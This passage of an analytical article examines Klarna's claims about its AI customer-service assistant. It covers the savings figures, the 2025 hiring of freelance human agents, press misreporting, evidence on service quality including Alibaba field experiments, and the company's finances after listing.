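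This reply holds for the chatbot but not for the larger claims. Siemiatkowski had said that AI could do every job, so comparing AI's savings with costs across the company is reasonable. Judging by Klarna's annual report, interest and credit losses came to about $950 million. Even with those excluded, the savings Peers listed would be only about 2.5% to 3.3% of the remaining costs.

However, Peers's list doesn't appear to include the salaries Klarna saved by not replacing employees who left. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, an assumed round figure, 930 fewer employees would save $93 million over a full year, more than twice the chatbot's saving. How much of that is due to AI depends on how many of those employees Klarna would have replaced without it, which nobody outside the company can know.

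The annual report is also more favorable to Klarna. Operating expenses before credit losses stayed at SEK 19.7 billion in 2024, and Klarna attributed the lack of growth to generative AI. Since interest costs within that total rose by SEK 1.5 billion, all other expenses must have fallen by about the same amount, or roughly $140 million. But the AI savings in Peers's list would explain less than half of that fall, even at the higher estimate of $64 million.

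### Why Klarna stressed AI before its listing

Klarna needed to regain investors' confidence after its valuation collapsed in 2022. By late 2024 analysts valued the company at about $14.6 billion, and it was reportedly hoping for more than $15 billion when it went public.

Investors often value a growing company at a multiple of its revenue. They tend to pay a higher multiple for a software company, which can serve more customers at little extra cost, than for a lender, which must fund each additional loan. Klarna's revenue was $2.8 billion in 2024, so a $15 billion valuation would be a little over five times revenue. Raising the multiple by one would add $2.8 billion to the company's value, about 70 times what the assistant saved in a year. According to the blog post on the prospectus, Klarna wanted to be valued at the multiples of an AI company rather than a bank with $9.5 billion in deposits.

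In announcing its IPO filing, Klarna introduced itself as an "AI-powered global payments network and shopping assistant", without mentioning that it was a bank. According to Xataka On, the Financial Times had predicted in 2024 that AI would be "a key selling point" for a listing. In City AM's *Klarna’s AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO*, Chris Jones of the consultancy PSE later said that an AI push was "probably a big benefit" in the run-up to a listing.

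Klarna reported net income of $21 million for 2024, but Fintech Takes found that this included a net gain of $171 million from the sale of Klarna Checkout. Without that gain, Klarna would have lost about $150 million before any tax effects. The promise of lower costs was therefore an important part of what it could offer investors, and it told them in the prospectus that it expected the number of employees to keep falling.

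## May 2025: Klarna starts recruiting human agents again

In April 2025, Klarna paused its plans to go public. On 8 May, Bloomberg published an interview in which Siemiatkowski said that cost-cutting had gone too far and that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service. The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran the full text as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

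### The Bloomberg interview

At Klarna's headquarters in Stockholm, Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor", and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He said Klarna would now invest in "the quality of the human support", and that it was critical for customers to know that "there will be always a human if you want".

According to the text that The Star carried, Siemiatkowski's pursuit of cost-cutting in general had gone too far. Bloomberg's updated version, *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025), narrowed this to cost-cutting "in customer service", which is more accurate because he announced no change of course elsewhere in the company. The updated headline is less accurate, because he did not say that Klarna's workforce would shrink more slowly. He expected a fifth of employees to keep leaving each year, taking the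 total from 3,000 to about 2,500, and thought the pace might increase.

What he meant by "lower quality" is also unclear. Bloomberg put the remark directly after a sentence about AI doing the work of 700 agents, so most readers took it as a criticism of the chatbot. But he didn't mention the chatbot in the words Bloomberg quoted, and his next sentence was about human support, which Klarna had also made cheaper by handing it to contractors. Later in May he complained that outsourced agents had "limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates", according to Floyd March's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (2025). He was probably criticising the outsourced service at least as much as the AI, though the quotation is too short to be sure.

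The promise of a human was not entirely new, since customers could already reach one in 2024 by typing "Agent". The heise online article *After AI offensive* pointed out that Klarna's customers had never had to rely on AI alone, because several thousand people at outside companies were still answering them. Siemiatkowski wanted to change who those people were.

### The pilot

Two of the new agents were working when the interview appeared. Siemiatkowski hoped that recruits like them would eventually replace the outsourced agents. If Klarna still used about 2,000 of them, the pilot had replaced at most one in a thousand.

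He had students, people in rural areas and Klarna's own users in mind for this "Uber type of setup", with remote work and flexible hours. He thought many of those users would enjoy working for the company.

Klarna had already been recruiting for almost three months. On 14 February it advertised for a *Freelance Operations Consultant* (2025) to answer customers by phone, chat and email. It wanted native Swedish speakers who had excelled at something, for example by earning an advanced degree, building a business or "pioneering research". That same month Siemiatkowski wrote on X that "in a world of AI nothing will be as valuable as humans!", as Fisher (2025) noted in *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*.

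Klarna published a second advertisement, *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant* (2025), on 13 March, the day before it announced the public filing of its prospectus. It now asked for experienced customer-service workers, people with a background in fields such as finance or operations, or students in at least their second year of a relevant degree. Recruits could choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, but had to supply their own Windows computer, headset and internet connection. They would answer customers, report recurring problems to Klarna's other teams and help refine its AI tools.

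Because Klarna required native Swedish, the pilot could at first replace only agents who served customers in Swedish. Most of the outsourced agents presumably worked in other languages.

Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that pay started at 400 kronor ($41.17), but didn't give a unit of time. The March advertisement offered 400 kronor an hour, with bonuses that might raise the total to 1,000. The workers were freelancers, who generally have to cover their own holidays, sick leave and social contributions, so 400 kronor an hour was worth less to them than the same wage would be to an employee. Klarna's *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant (Fully Remote - Sweden)* (2026), posted in June 2026, still offered 400 kronor an hour, excluding value-added tax, and required applicants to register as self-employed.

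Even so, the new agents do not look cheap. At 160 hours a month, each would cost Klarna about $79,000 a year before any bonus. The saving Klarna claimed for the assistant implies that an outsourced agent cost about $57,000 a year, including the contractor's overheads and profit. The comparison is rough because $57,000 is an average across many countries, and Swedish speakers probably cost more than most.

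Klarna's account of the hiring counts against two explanations that appeared in the press. Fisher suggested that the change might be partly financial, because in-house work is often cheaper. Pastor, in *Klarna Claimed Its AI Was Doing the Work of 700 Employees*, called the recruits "cheap labor" and thought Klarna wanted them instead of experienced professionals. But Klarna listed experienced customer-service workers first among the people it wanted. Paying more per hour for better-educated people also fits Siemiatkowski's statement that too much weight had been put on cost.

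### Recruiting without rehiring

Klarna would deal with the new agents directly rather than through a contractor, but it was offering them freelance contracts. The Star was therefore only partly right to call them "employees", as were Fisher and heise online to describe the plan as insourcing. Freelancers would not normally count towards Klarna's headcount, so it could recruit any number of them and still report a shrinking workforce.

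Klarna kept shrinking, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from these freelancers, it would go on not replacing people who left. In June, Edgecliffe-Johnson reported in *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski's blunt truths about Klarna's AI-first future* (2025) that the company was losing 10 to 15 people a week through attrition. At that rate it would lose 520 to 780 people a year, or 17% to 26% of a workforce of 3,000, consistent with the 20% Siemiatkowski usually gave. Klarna also had about ten ordinary vacancies in mid-2025, according to Allwork.Space's *Klarna Cuts 40% of Jobs as AI Starts Replacing Human Roles* (2025), which drew on a CNBC report.

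There is no known case of Klarna, or one of its contractors, dismissing an agent because of the assistant and then asking that agent to return, although several journalists wrote that Klarna was "rehiring" people. Edgecliffe-Johnson wrote that Siemiatkowski was "rehiring some flesh-and-blood customer service agents", but the word is the journalist's and the article names nobody who came back. Futurism later claimed that Klarna had rushed to get back both the employees and the contractors it had cut, but in its advertisements Klarna didn't appeal to former agents or ask about earlier work for the company.

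The requirements did not exclude former agents either. Some of the Swedish service staff whom Klarna offered to transfer to Foundever in 2023 would easily have met them, and one or two may have applied. They would have been returning to Klarna's customers on a freelance contract after a transfer to a contractor, which is quite different from an employer admitting it was wrong to replace them with AI.

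Siemiatkowski maintained that there was nobody to call back. In a podcast later reported by CX Dive, he said that the outsourced agents had moved to other work and that "nobody lost their job". As in 2024, he gave no evidence. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson that Klarna's own employees go "on the bench" when their roles disappear, until a colleague resigns, and that 80% of them find another position within days. He didn't say what happens to the rest.

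If the pilot grew as he hoped, freelancers would take over the difficult questions from the outsourced agents, who had already lost the easy ones to the assistant in 2024.

### Klarna's clarifications

Klarna played down the change almost at once. By 9 May its spokesperson had told Ivanova that "we’re very much still AI-first". *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) quoted another comment that described the pilot as part of a "dual-track approach" and "not a step back from automation". Klarna had good reason to stress its commitment to AI, since it still hoped to list its shares and had presented itself to investors as an AI company.

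Spokesperson Clare Nordstrom gave CX Dive the fullest account. "AI solves the easy stuff," she wrote, while "our experts handle the moments that matter". She said the assistant still dealt with two-thirds of inquiries, and that since its launch response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25%. The last two figures are almost certainly old results, so they don't show how well the assistant was working in 2025. A fall from 11 minutes to 2 is a fall of 82%, and both the 11 minutes and the 25% come from the press release of February 2024.

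On 16 May, Siemiatkowski told Alex Kantrowitz (2025), who writes the newsletter Big Technology, that the headlines were wrong and Klarna was giving AI more customer-service work. He said the assistant could now explain to customers why Klarna had turned them down for certain services, which it couldn't do at launch, and was "eating up into level-two support", the cases that first-level agents pass on. People would take the more demanding conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced.

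The two plans are compatible. Suppose contractors' agents handle 100 cases, of which 60 are simple, 20 are moderately hard and 20 are very hard. The AI assistant takes over the simple cases in its first year and starts on the moderately hard ones in its second. If Klarna then gives the very hard cases to better-paid freelancers, the assistant and the people Klarna recruits directly both handle more cases than before, while the contractors handle fewer.

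His figures are harder to reconcile with those for the assistant's first month. He said the assistant was handling about 1.3 million "errands" a month, which had previously taken about 800 people. That implies 5.9 minutes of human work per errand, while the first month's figures, 2.3 million conversations and 700 agents, implied 2.9 minutes per conversation. The assistant may have been getting harder questions, as he said, but that alone would have had to double the average. It also wouldn't explain the drop in volume. If 1.3 million and 2.3 million were both two-thirds of all chats, the total had fallen by more than 40% while Klarna was gaining customers. It seems likelier that the units differ and an errand often involves more than one conversation, in which case the two figures can't be compared to tell whether the assistant's workload grew.

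Siemiatkowski conceded to Kantrowitz that he belonged in "the Elon Musk box" of people who say everything will happen in three months when it will probably take three years. He also admitted, in remarks reported by March, that Klarna had not been "the best company in the world" at phone menus and FAQ pages. This supports Orosz's view that Klarna could have automated its simple questions earlier without a language model. March also concluded that other companies had struggled to match Klarna's results because they had less of this easy work left to automate.

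"Two things can be true at the same time," he told an audience at the SXSW festival in London in June, according to Davis (2025), in *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*. AI would take the boring work, and human service was "always going to be a VIP thing", like clothes that people pay more for because they are hand-stitched. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson much the same, adding that customers might pay a premium for human service.

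That is an odd way to describe something Klarna had promised to everyone a month earlier, since a human available to any customer on request is not a privilege. He may have meant only that talking to a person would feel special once most service was automated. In the later podcast he said Klarna should offer a human to everyone who wanted one, which is closer to its May promise.

### The headlines

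Gizmodo's *Klarna Hiring Back Human Help After Going All-In on AI* described the company as being on a "human hiring spree" when two agents were working. It also reported that Klarna had cut its workforce from 3,800 to 2,000, but 2,000 was a long-term target and about 3,000 people still worked there.

On 13 May, Wilkins wrote in Futurism's *Company Regrets Replacing All Those Pesky Human Workers With AI* that Klarna had got rid of its customer-service team in 2024. Slashdot's *Klarna Pivots Back To Humans After AI Experiment Fails* repeated the claim, citing Futurism. But Klarna had moved much of its in-house service work to contractors in 2023, before the assistant existed. IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI* said in its headline that Klarna was "scrambling to rehire humans after customer backlash", although Siemiatkowski mentioned no backlash to Bloomberg.

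The most damaging error involved the number 700. Pastor wrote that Klarna had laid off 700 people in 2022 and then brought in AI to do their jobs. Mousicos likewise wrote that it had laid them off "to make way for the new technology". But Klarna made those cuts months before ChatGPT was released. The mistake matters because a story about rehiring needs people the company had dismissed, and 700 laid-off employees fit that description much better than Klarna's outsourced agents do.

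The Independent made the strongest claim in the headline of *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers* (2025), which continued "It now wants some of them back". The article describes the pilot, its two agents and the plan to recruit students and people in rural areas, but does not mention former workers. The newspaper later amended the article "to better reflect the timeline of changes at Klarna", but a republished copy with that note still carries the headline.

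The change of direction that journalists reported was real. Siemiatkowski had said in December that AI could already do every job, and five months later he was promising customers a human and calling the emphasis on cost unfortunate. How to describe the change was partly a matter of taste. The trade publication Finextra ran two nearly identical versions of its report. *Klarna takes foot off AI gas* says the company is "rowing back" on its strategy, while in *Klarna rethinks AI customer service push* the company says it is "evolving" the strategy.

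## Did service quality fall? The evidence for and against

Most journalists took Siemiatkowski's "lower quality" as an admission that customers had been getting worse service. But later that month, Klarna claimed in its first-quarter report to investors that there had been "no drop in consumer satisfaction following the rollout of our AI assistant" (quoted by CX Dive). It also said in the report that it was serving more customers "with consistently high quality, and at a fraction of the previous cost" (quoted in an earlier CX Dive article). In its third-quarter presentation, Klarna described satisfaction with the assistant as "on-par" with satisfaction with human agents, as it had in February 2024.

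None of these passages contains a score. "No drop" would be true whether the average rating had stayed at 4.5 out of 5 or at 3. Klarna's comparison also starts with the rollout in early 2024, so it would not show any decline in 2023, when the company was moving its own service team to contractors.

### Klarna's figures from 2025

The 82% improvement in response times that Klarna cited in May 2025 was almost certainly the earlier drop in resolution time from 11 minutes to 2. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) still gave those two figures in September. These figures are weak evidence of quality because a customer who gets a useless answer and gives up may also have a short chat.

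Klarna's spokesperson, Clare Nordstrom, told CX Dive that faster resolution was "leading to a 25% drop in repeat issues". It isn't obvious why speed alone would do that, and the percentage alone doesn't show how common repeat issues still are. The number of customers coming back with the same problem could have fallen from 40 in 100 to 30, or from 8 in 100 to 6, and service would be much better in the second case.

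Klarna also reported that customer service cost it $0.19 per transaction in the first quarter of 2025, down from $0.32 two years earlier. Finextra carried the company's statement that it had achieved this "whilst maintaining customer satisfaction levels". The cost figure is not evidence about quality, because cheap answers from the assistant would lower it whether they were good or bad, and so would a drop in the number of purchases that went wrong. The assistant also did not exist for about the first ten months of the period.

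The newest figure was a *net promoter score* of 73, which is high on a scale from -100 to 100. A company asks customers how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend it, then subtracts the percentage who answer 0 to 6 ("detractors") from the percentage who answer 9 or 10 ("promoters"). For example, a company with 80% promoters and 7% detractors scores 73.

But the score measures what people think of Klarna as a whole. On Klarna's third-quarter earnings call, Siemiatkowski gave it alongside figures for brand trust and brand awareness, and discussed the assistant only later. Many customers presumably like Klarna because it lets them pay in instalments without interest. Suppose a tenth of the people surveyed had recently contacted customer service, and bad service turned a fifth of them from promoters into detractors. That is 2% of everyone surveyed, and the score would fall by only 4 points.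 Detecting any fall would also require an earlier score for comparison.

### Kate Leggett's criticism

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted to cost containment" and was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". She said customers complained that the assistant gave generic answers and could not handle complicated questions, and that Klarna had lost service representatives with "institutional knowledge". She warned that customers who keep getting poor service eventually leave.

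The article contains no evidence from her for any of this, not even a count of complaints or an example of a bad chat. Some of it is still likely to be true. When Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024, its answers mostly repeated Klarna's documentation, which a customer with an unusual problem could fairly call generic. Siemiatkowski himself told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that there were "a lot of complex queries" the assistant didn't resolve well, which supports her claim about complicated questions.

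Her point about lost knowledge is weaker. By the time the assistant went live, Klarna's agents worked for contractors, and nobody has documented that it led to layoffs of experienced agents. Klarna may have lost knowledge anyway when it transferred its own team in 2023 or when contractors moved experienced agents to other clients. As for customers leaving, Klarna had 114 million active users in the third quarter of 2025, up 32% in a year. That growth could conceal some departures, but it doesn't suggest that Klarna was driving customers away.

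Leggett also agreed with Klarna about a good deal. She called its many simple, repetitive questions "a perfect candidate for AI", and her complaint was about the other questions.

In early May, Julie Geller of Info-Tech Research Group told CX Dive that customers had "increasingly voiced frustration over impersonal interactions and limited access to human help". Within a month, after Klarna's first-quarter report, she told the publication that satisfaction had probably held up because Klarna was giving the assistant the easy requests. She offered no data from Klarna for either statement. CX Dive also cites a survey by the software company Verint in which more than two-thirds of customers reported a bad experience with a chatbot, most often because it couldn't answer their questions. This is a reason to expect problems at Klarna, but the survey was about chatbots in general.

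By the summer, some of the press had begun to report the decline as fact. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*, for example, refers to "declining service quality and customer dissatisfaction" without qualification.

### What "lower quality" referred to

Klarna's statements are easier to reconcile if Siemiatkowski was criticising its outsourced human agents. His next sentence, about human support, suggests that he was, because the obvious remedy for a bad chatbot would have been to improve it. The rest of his wording allows this reading but doesn't settle it. He said that cost had weighed too heavily "when organising this", and the quotation doesn't explain what "this" is, though "organising" suits arranging a workforce better than installing software. In the text that The Star carried, the journalist introduces the remark by writing that "that strategy isn't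 the right fit any more", shortly after a sentence about outsourcing more operations and turning to AI, so the strategy could be either or both.

However, in the remarks that March reported, he said that although AI was often more efficient at basic tasks, such as checking a payment, satisfaction "tends to be higher with a skilled agent" when the problem is complex. In September he told Reuters that Klarna had "over indexed a little bit on that". The journalists took "that" to mean using AI to cut costs at the expense of service and products, but the meaning of this quotation, too, depends on what a pronoun refers to.

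The outsourcing reading probably fits the May interview better, but it helps Klarna's case less than it might seem to, because Klarna also compared its assistant with the outsourced agents. If those agents had "limited product knowledge", as Siemiatkowski complained later that month, matching their customer ratings was not a very high standard. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that the company's main condition for the launch had been customer satisfaction equal to or above the human level. Klarna could have met that condition, seen no drop afterwards and still had mediocre service the whole time. "Consistently high quality" is the one phrase that this reading can't justify, because the human support Klarna still relied on for its hardest questions would not have needed the investment Siemiatkowski was promising if it was already of high quality in May 2025.

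### How easy questions can flatter a chatbot

Another weakness of the claim that the assistant was on par with people is that it compares averages over different questions. In the following example, the AI handles two-thirds of the chats, as at Klarna, but the other numbers are invented.

A company receives 800 simple chats and 200 hard ones. The AI satisfies 88% of customers with simple questions and 30% of those with hard ones. Human agents do better on both, satisfying 90% and 60%. The company sends most of the simple chats to the AI and most of the hard ones to people.

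| Type of chat | Handled by AI | Satisfied | Handled by humans | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 650 | 572 (88%) | 150 | 135 (90%) |
| Hard | 17 | 5 (30%) | 183 | 110 (60%) |
| All | 667 | 577 (87%) | 333 | 245 (74%) |

The AI scores 87% and the humans 74% in the bottom row, but the AI does worse than the humans in every other row. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the AI was much better.

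If people had handled all 1,000 chats, 840 customers would have been satisfied. With the AI, 822 are satisfied, a drop of 1.8 percentage points that a company could easily overlook or attribute to something else. The human agents' average satisfaction rate falls from 84% to 74%, although none of them is doing a worse job. A manager who saw that lower average might well decide to invest in the quality of human support.

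Suppose the company is pleased with the 87% and gives the AI another 100 of the hard chats. The AI's average drops to 79% and the humans' rises to 79%, so the two are exactly on par. But only 792 customers are satisfied, 48 fewer than if people had handled every chat.

The example depends on the AI being slightly worse at simple questions. If it satisfied 92% of those customers in the original division of work, the total would be 848, and service would have improved overall even with the AI only half as good as people at the hard questions. This matters for Leggett's criticism because an assistant that can't answer complicated questions does little harm if it quickly hands them to someone who can, but a great deal if customers can't get past it.

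Customers also sort themselves between the chatbot and human agents in ways Klarna doesn't control. About 30% of customers did not use the chatbot in 2024, many of them because they asked for an agent at once. Ratings from people who dislike chatbots therefore counted toward the human agents' average instead of the chatbot's. The same may be true of ratings from customers who spent ten minutes getting nowhere with the chatbot before reaching a person, depending on whether Klarna assigns those ratings to the chatbot or the agent.

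### Experiments at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much better controlled test of a similar system. In August 2024, the Chinese retailer Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer-service workers on its Taobao marketplace into two groups. In one group, an AI conducted certain standard chats by itself while the worker supervised and could take over. Workers in the other group handled all their chats themselves. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups are good evidence of the AI's effects.

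In the standard chats, which Alibaba had judged suitable for AI, the AI group's conversations were about 16% shorter, and the number of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days did not change significantly. But ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, so limiting AI to easy questions was not enough to protect satisfaction.

Across all chats, ratings did not change significantly. The standard chats were 5.8% of the total, so a fall of 0.41 points in them lowers the overall average by only 0.02. Workers with the AI also got slightly better ratings in their other chats, apparently because they had fewer distractions. Alibaba could truthfully have announced that its AI had caused no drop in customer satisfaction.

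Klarna would have been less likely than Alibaba to miss such a fall. Its assistant handled two-thirds of chats, so a fall of 0.41 points in those chats would lower the overall average by about 0.27 points. Klarna's report of "no drop" is therefore better evidence than the same report from Alibaba would have been, provided that Klarna averaged over all its customer-service contacts.

Wang and colleagues separately examined 11,069 chats that the AI had started. It finished only 35% of them without human help, and those took about half as long as similar chats with a human worker. The paper gives the saving as 64.6%, but that is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to about 48%. Customers were no more likely to come back after these chats, but they rated them 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the AI's manner. If they are right, a company can't track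 repeat inquiries instead of asking customers what they thought, and Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries is compatible with people disliking the assistant.

When the AI reached its limits and a worker took over, the chats took longer, but customers were as satisfied as those who had a human from the start. When the monitoring software called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower, and the share of customers who came back was 6 percentage points higher. Workers also wrote less and offered fewer solutions in those chats. These results come from matching similar chats, not from random assignment, so the frustrated customers may have had worse problems to begin with. Still, the results suggest that Klarna's promise of "always a human if you want" helps customers much more if they reach that person early.

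AI that assists human agents has done better with customers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another randomised experiment on Taobao, in which the AI diagnosed the problem and suggested messages that agents could use, edit or ignore. Service became faster and ratings rose, but repeat contacts did not change significantly. The least successful agents gained the most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers contacted support again, possibly because the tool distracted those agents from the chat.

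In an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant raised technical-support agents' productivity by 15%, and by up to 30% among the less experienced, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Ni and colleagues note that average customer satisfaction hardly changed. Both studies are relevant to the co-pilot that Klarna gave its agents in 2023, but they are poor evidence about the chatbot, which talks to customers with no agent to correct its drafts.

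### A test Klarna could run

Klarna could settle most of this with a month-long experiment. It would sort incoming chats by type of problem, send a random 1% straight to human agents, and send the rest to the assistant as usual. When comparing the results, it would have to count every customer in their original group, including those who demanded an agent immediately or moved from the assistant to a person, to avoid the sorting that distorts the present averages. It would also have to count later phone calls and emails about the same problem, since some people who give up on a chat try another way.

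At the volume implied by the assistant's first month, 1% of chats is about 34,500. If 17% of customers left a rating, and ratings varied as much as they did at Alibaba, Klarna could detect a difference of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, or about a fifth of a point within each of ten equally common types of problem. The test would cost Klarna at most about $50,000, based on the saving of $1.45 per chat implied by its own forecast.

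Reviewers could also grade a sample of the transcripts without knowing whether a person or the assistant wrote the answers. Siemiatkowski said on Klarna's earnings call that the company's staff already examine 5,000 customer interactions in detail every week.

To find out whether cheap outsourcing was the real problem, Klarna would also need to randomly assign the human chats to either contractors' agents or the people it recruits directly. Siemiatkowski later said that satisfaction with the recruits was "through the roof", CX Dive reported, but he gave no figure and didn't say which questions the recruits had been answering.

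## After the reversal: Klarna from September 2025 to November 2026

Klarna sold its shares to the public on 9 September 2025, four months after Siemiatkowski said that cost-cutting had gone too far. He told Reuters that day that the company had been trying to "course correct" for six months. By his account, the correction began in early March, between Klarna's two advertisements for freelance agents and two months before he announced it to Bloomberg.

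Reuters also reported that Klarna was "back to hiring people" and had more than two dozen open positions, up from about ten in mid-2025. Klarna had been losing 10 to 15 employees a week, so filling every vacancy would have replaced only about two weeks of departures. Reuters did not specify what the jobs were, and some or all of them may have been outside customer service. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg Television that autumn that "we're simply not recruiting," according to HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief*. This was a slight exaggeration, since the vacancies came to about 1% of the workforce.

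His view of savings had changed more than his view of hiring. Klarna had saved about $2 million by replacing Salesforce's software with its own tools, but he told Reuters that investors were "not going to be cheering" about that and would look at growth and what Klarna offered its customers. Six months earlier, Klarna had listed AI savings of about the same size in its prospectus.

### The listing

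The shares sold for $40 each, which valued Klarna at $15 billion. Most of the $1.37 billion that Reuters reported Klarna had raised went to existing shareholders. According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, these shareholders sold 29.3 million shares, while the company issued 5 million new ones. Klarna therefore received $200 million, or $169 million after costs. Siemiatkowski owned about 7% of the company and sold none of his shares.

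Munis (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, that by mid-February 2026 Klarna's share price had dropped about 59% since the listing. If that drop is measured from the offering price, Klarna was worth about $6 billion, close to its July 2022 low of $6.7 billion. Investors had paid a little over five times the previous year's revenue at the listing, but were now paying less than twice Klarna's 2025 revenue of $3.5 billion. Any amount that talk of AI had added to the price in September was no longer enough for Klarna to be valued like a software company.

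Klarna also began to describe itself differently. Klarna (2025) called itself an "AI-Powered Digital Bank" in the headline of its third-quarter results for 2025. A year later, Klarna (2026) called itself a network for everyday finances in the German version of its third-quarter results announcement.

### Did office staff move into customer support?

Some accounts describe Klarna moving office staff into customer support that autumn, but the evidence is poor. Reuters did not mention it when reporting the change of course in September, nor did Klarna in its third-quarter press release.

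It could still have happened on a small scale. Siemiatkowski had said in June that employees whose roles disappeared waited "on the bench" for another position, and some of those positions may have been in customer service. The story may also be a garbled account of something else Klarna did. On the third-quarter earnings call, Klarna described a weekly routine of more than 200 customer interviews and a detailed review of customer interactions, which together produced about 75 proposals for improvements. Its annual report said it encouraged all employees to suggest improvements based on such interactions. Office staff were therefore probably spending more time studying customers' problems than before, which is a different job from answering customers.

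### 853 agents

On 18 November 2025, Klarna presented its third-quarter results, its first as a listed company. Siemiatkowski said on the earnings call that the AI assistant "used to do about 700 full time jobs" and was now doing about 853, saving $60 million.

He did not say when the assistant had been doing the work of 700 agents. Klarna announced that figure in February 2024, and by March 2025 it was claiming more than 800 in its prospectus. CX Dive instead reported 700 as the figure "in the beginning of the year", which would mean growth of 22% in about ten months. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* is closer to Klarna's own dates, giving 700 for the first month and 800 for "this year". Measured from the prospectus, the assistant's work grew by at most 7% in about eight months.

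That is slow for a company growing as fast as Klarna. Klarna says the value of purchases made through it rose by 23% in the year to the third quarter, or about 15% over eight months at the same pace. If the assistant had been handling a fixed share of customer service, its workload should have grown at roughly that rate, and faster if it had also been taking over harder cases, as Siemiatkowski told Alex Kantrowitz in May. Customers may have had fewer questions per purchase. Klarna may also have changed how it converts chats into a number of full-time agents, a calculation it has never published. Without the method, there is no way to tell whether the figure of 853 is comparable with the earlier ones, though its exactness suggests careful measurement.

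Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence helps Klarna double revenues with half the staff* (2025) also cited the 853 figure as evidence that AI had taken on the work of departing Klarna employees. But the figure measures work that contractors' agents would otherwise have done, so it explains hardly any of the 2,600 jobs that had disappeared from Klarna's payroll since 2022.

### $60 million over what period?

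Neither Siemiatkowski nor CX Dive said what period the $60 million covers. Dividing the amount by the number of agents helps narrow down the period.

If Klarna saved $60 million in the third quarter alone, each of the 853 agents would have cost it about $281,000 a year. That is far more than companies pay for customer service, so the saving must cover a longer period. If it covers the first nine months of 2025, each agent would have cost about $94,000 a year, still well above the $57,000 implied by Klarna's original forecast.

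If the $60 million is the total since the launch in early 2024, it includes the $39 million Klarna had claimed for 2024 and leaves only $21 million for the first nine months of 2025. The monthly saving would then have fallen by about a third while the assistant was doing more work. That could have happened if, for instance, Klarna had begun to subtract the AI's running costs, but it would be odd for the company to promote a declining saving to investors.

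The saving is most likely annual. That would be about $70,000 per agent, which is somewhat above the 2024 figure but believable. The assistant would then be saving Klarna the equivalent of about 1.7% of its revenue.

### What customer service cost

Customer service and operations cost Klarna $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. CX Dive noted that costs rose "even with" the $60 million in savings. A growing company can save money on each customer while its total costs rise.

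Klarna had 114 million active customers in the quarter, 32% more than a year earlier, so the cost per customer fell by about 10%, from 49 cents to 44. These figures use adjusted costs, which leave out items such as employees' share awards. The unadjusted costs in Klarna's release rose from $44 million to $53 million, which gives a fall of about 9% per customer.

By the following summer the cost per customer had gone up again. According to Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), adjusted costs rose from $48 million to $57 million in a year, while the number of active customers grew by 8%.

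| Quarter | Service and operations cost | Active customers | Cost per customer | Cost per $100 of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | $42m | about 86m | 49 cents | about 15.8 cents |
| Q2 2025 | $48m | 111m | 43 cents | 15.4 cents |
| Q3 2025 | $50m | 114m | 44 cents | 15.3 cents |
| Q2 2026 | $57m | 120m | 48 cents | 15.6 cents |

Service appears 10% more expensive per customer when the second quarters are compared, but 10% cheaper when the third quarters are compared. The later rise is smaller, about 5%, in unadjusted costs, and exchange rates also account for part of it.

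The cost per customer is not a very good measure, though. Klarna counts as active anyone who has bought something, made a payment or logged in to its app in the past 12 months. Somebody who bought one pair of shoes eleven months ago counts as much as somebody who uses Klarna every week, but the weekly user is much more likely to need help. When Klarna signs up many occasional customers, as it did in 2025, the cost per customer falls even if the service desk works as before.

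The last column is steadier because customers' questions tend to arise from purchases. The cost per $100 of purchases hardly changed, falling by about 3% between the two third quarters and rising by about 1% between the two second quarters. In 2024 it had fallen by about a quarter, because Klarna spent 15% less on service and operations, according to figures in Fintech Takes, while purchases grew by about 14%. The assistant's effect on costs seems to have come mostly in its first year.

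The flat line also makes it unlikely that Klarna hired people on a large scale. If it had replaced 2,000 outsourced agents with freelancers on the terms it advertised in Sweden, at about $79,000 a year each instead of $57,000, its quarterly costs would have risen by about $11 million. The actual increase between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 was $9 million, and growth in purchases accounts for nearly all of it. Freelancers in other countries might cost less than Swedish ones, so Klarna could have replaced some of the agents without a visible change in these figures, but it almost certainly didn't replace all of them.

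### A workforce that shrank more slowly

Klarna had 2,907 employees when it reported its third-quarter results in 2025, down 47% from the 5,527 that Banking Dive listed for the end of 2022. On the earnings call, Siemiatkowski said the reduction came from natural attrition, not layoffs.

That is fair if the count starts at the end of 2022, except for the service staff who moved to contractors in 2023. It is wrong for the larger fall he described on Bloomberg Television, from 7,400 employees to about 3,000. More than 40% of that fall came before the end of 2022, the year Klarna laid people off. HRreview nevertheless put "without layoffs" in its headline.

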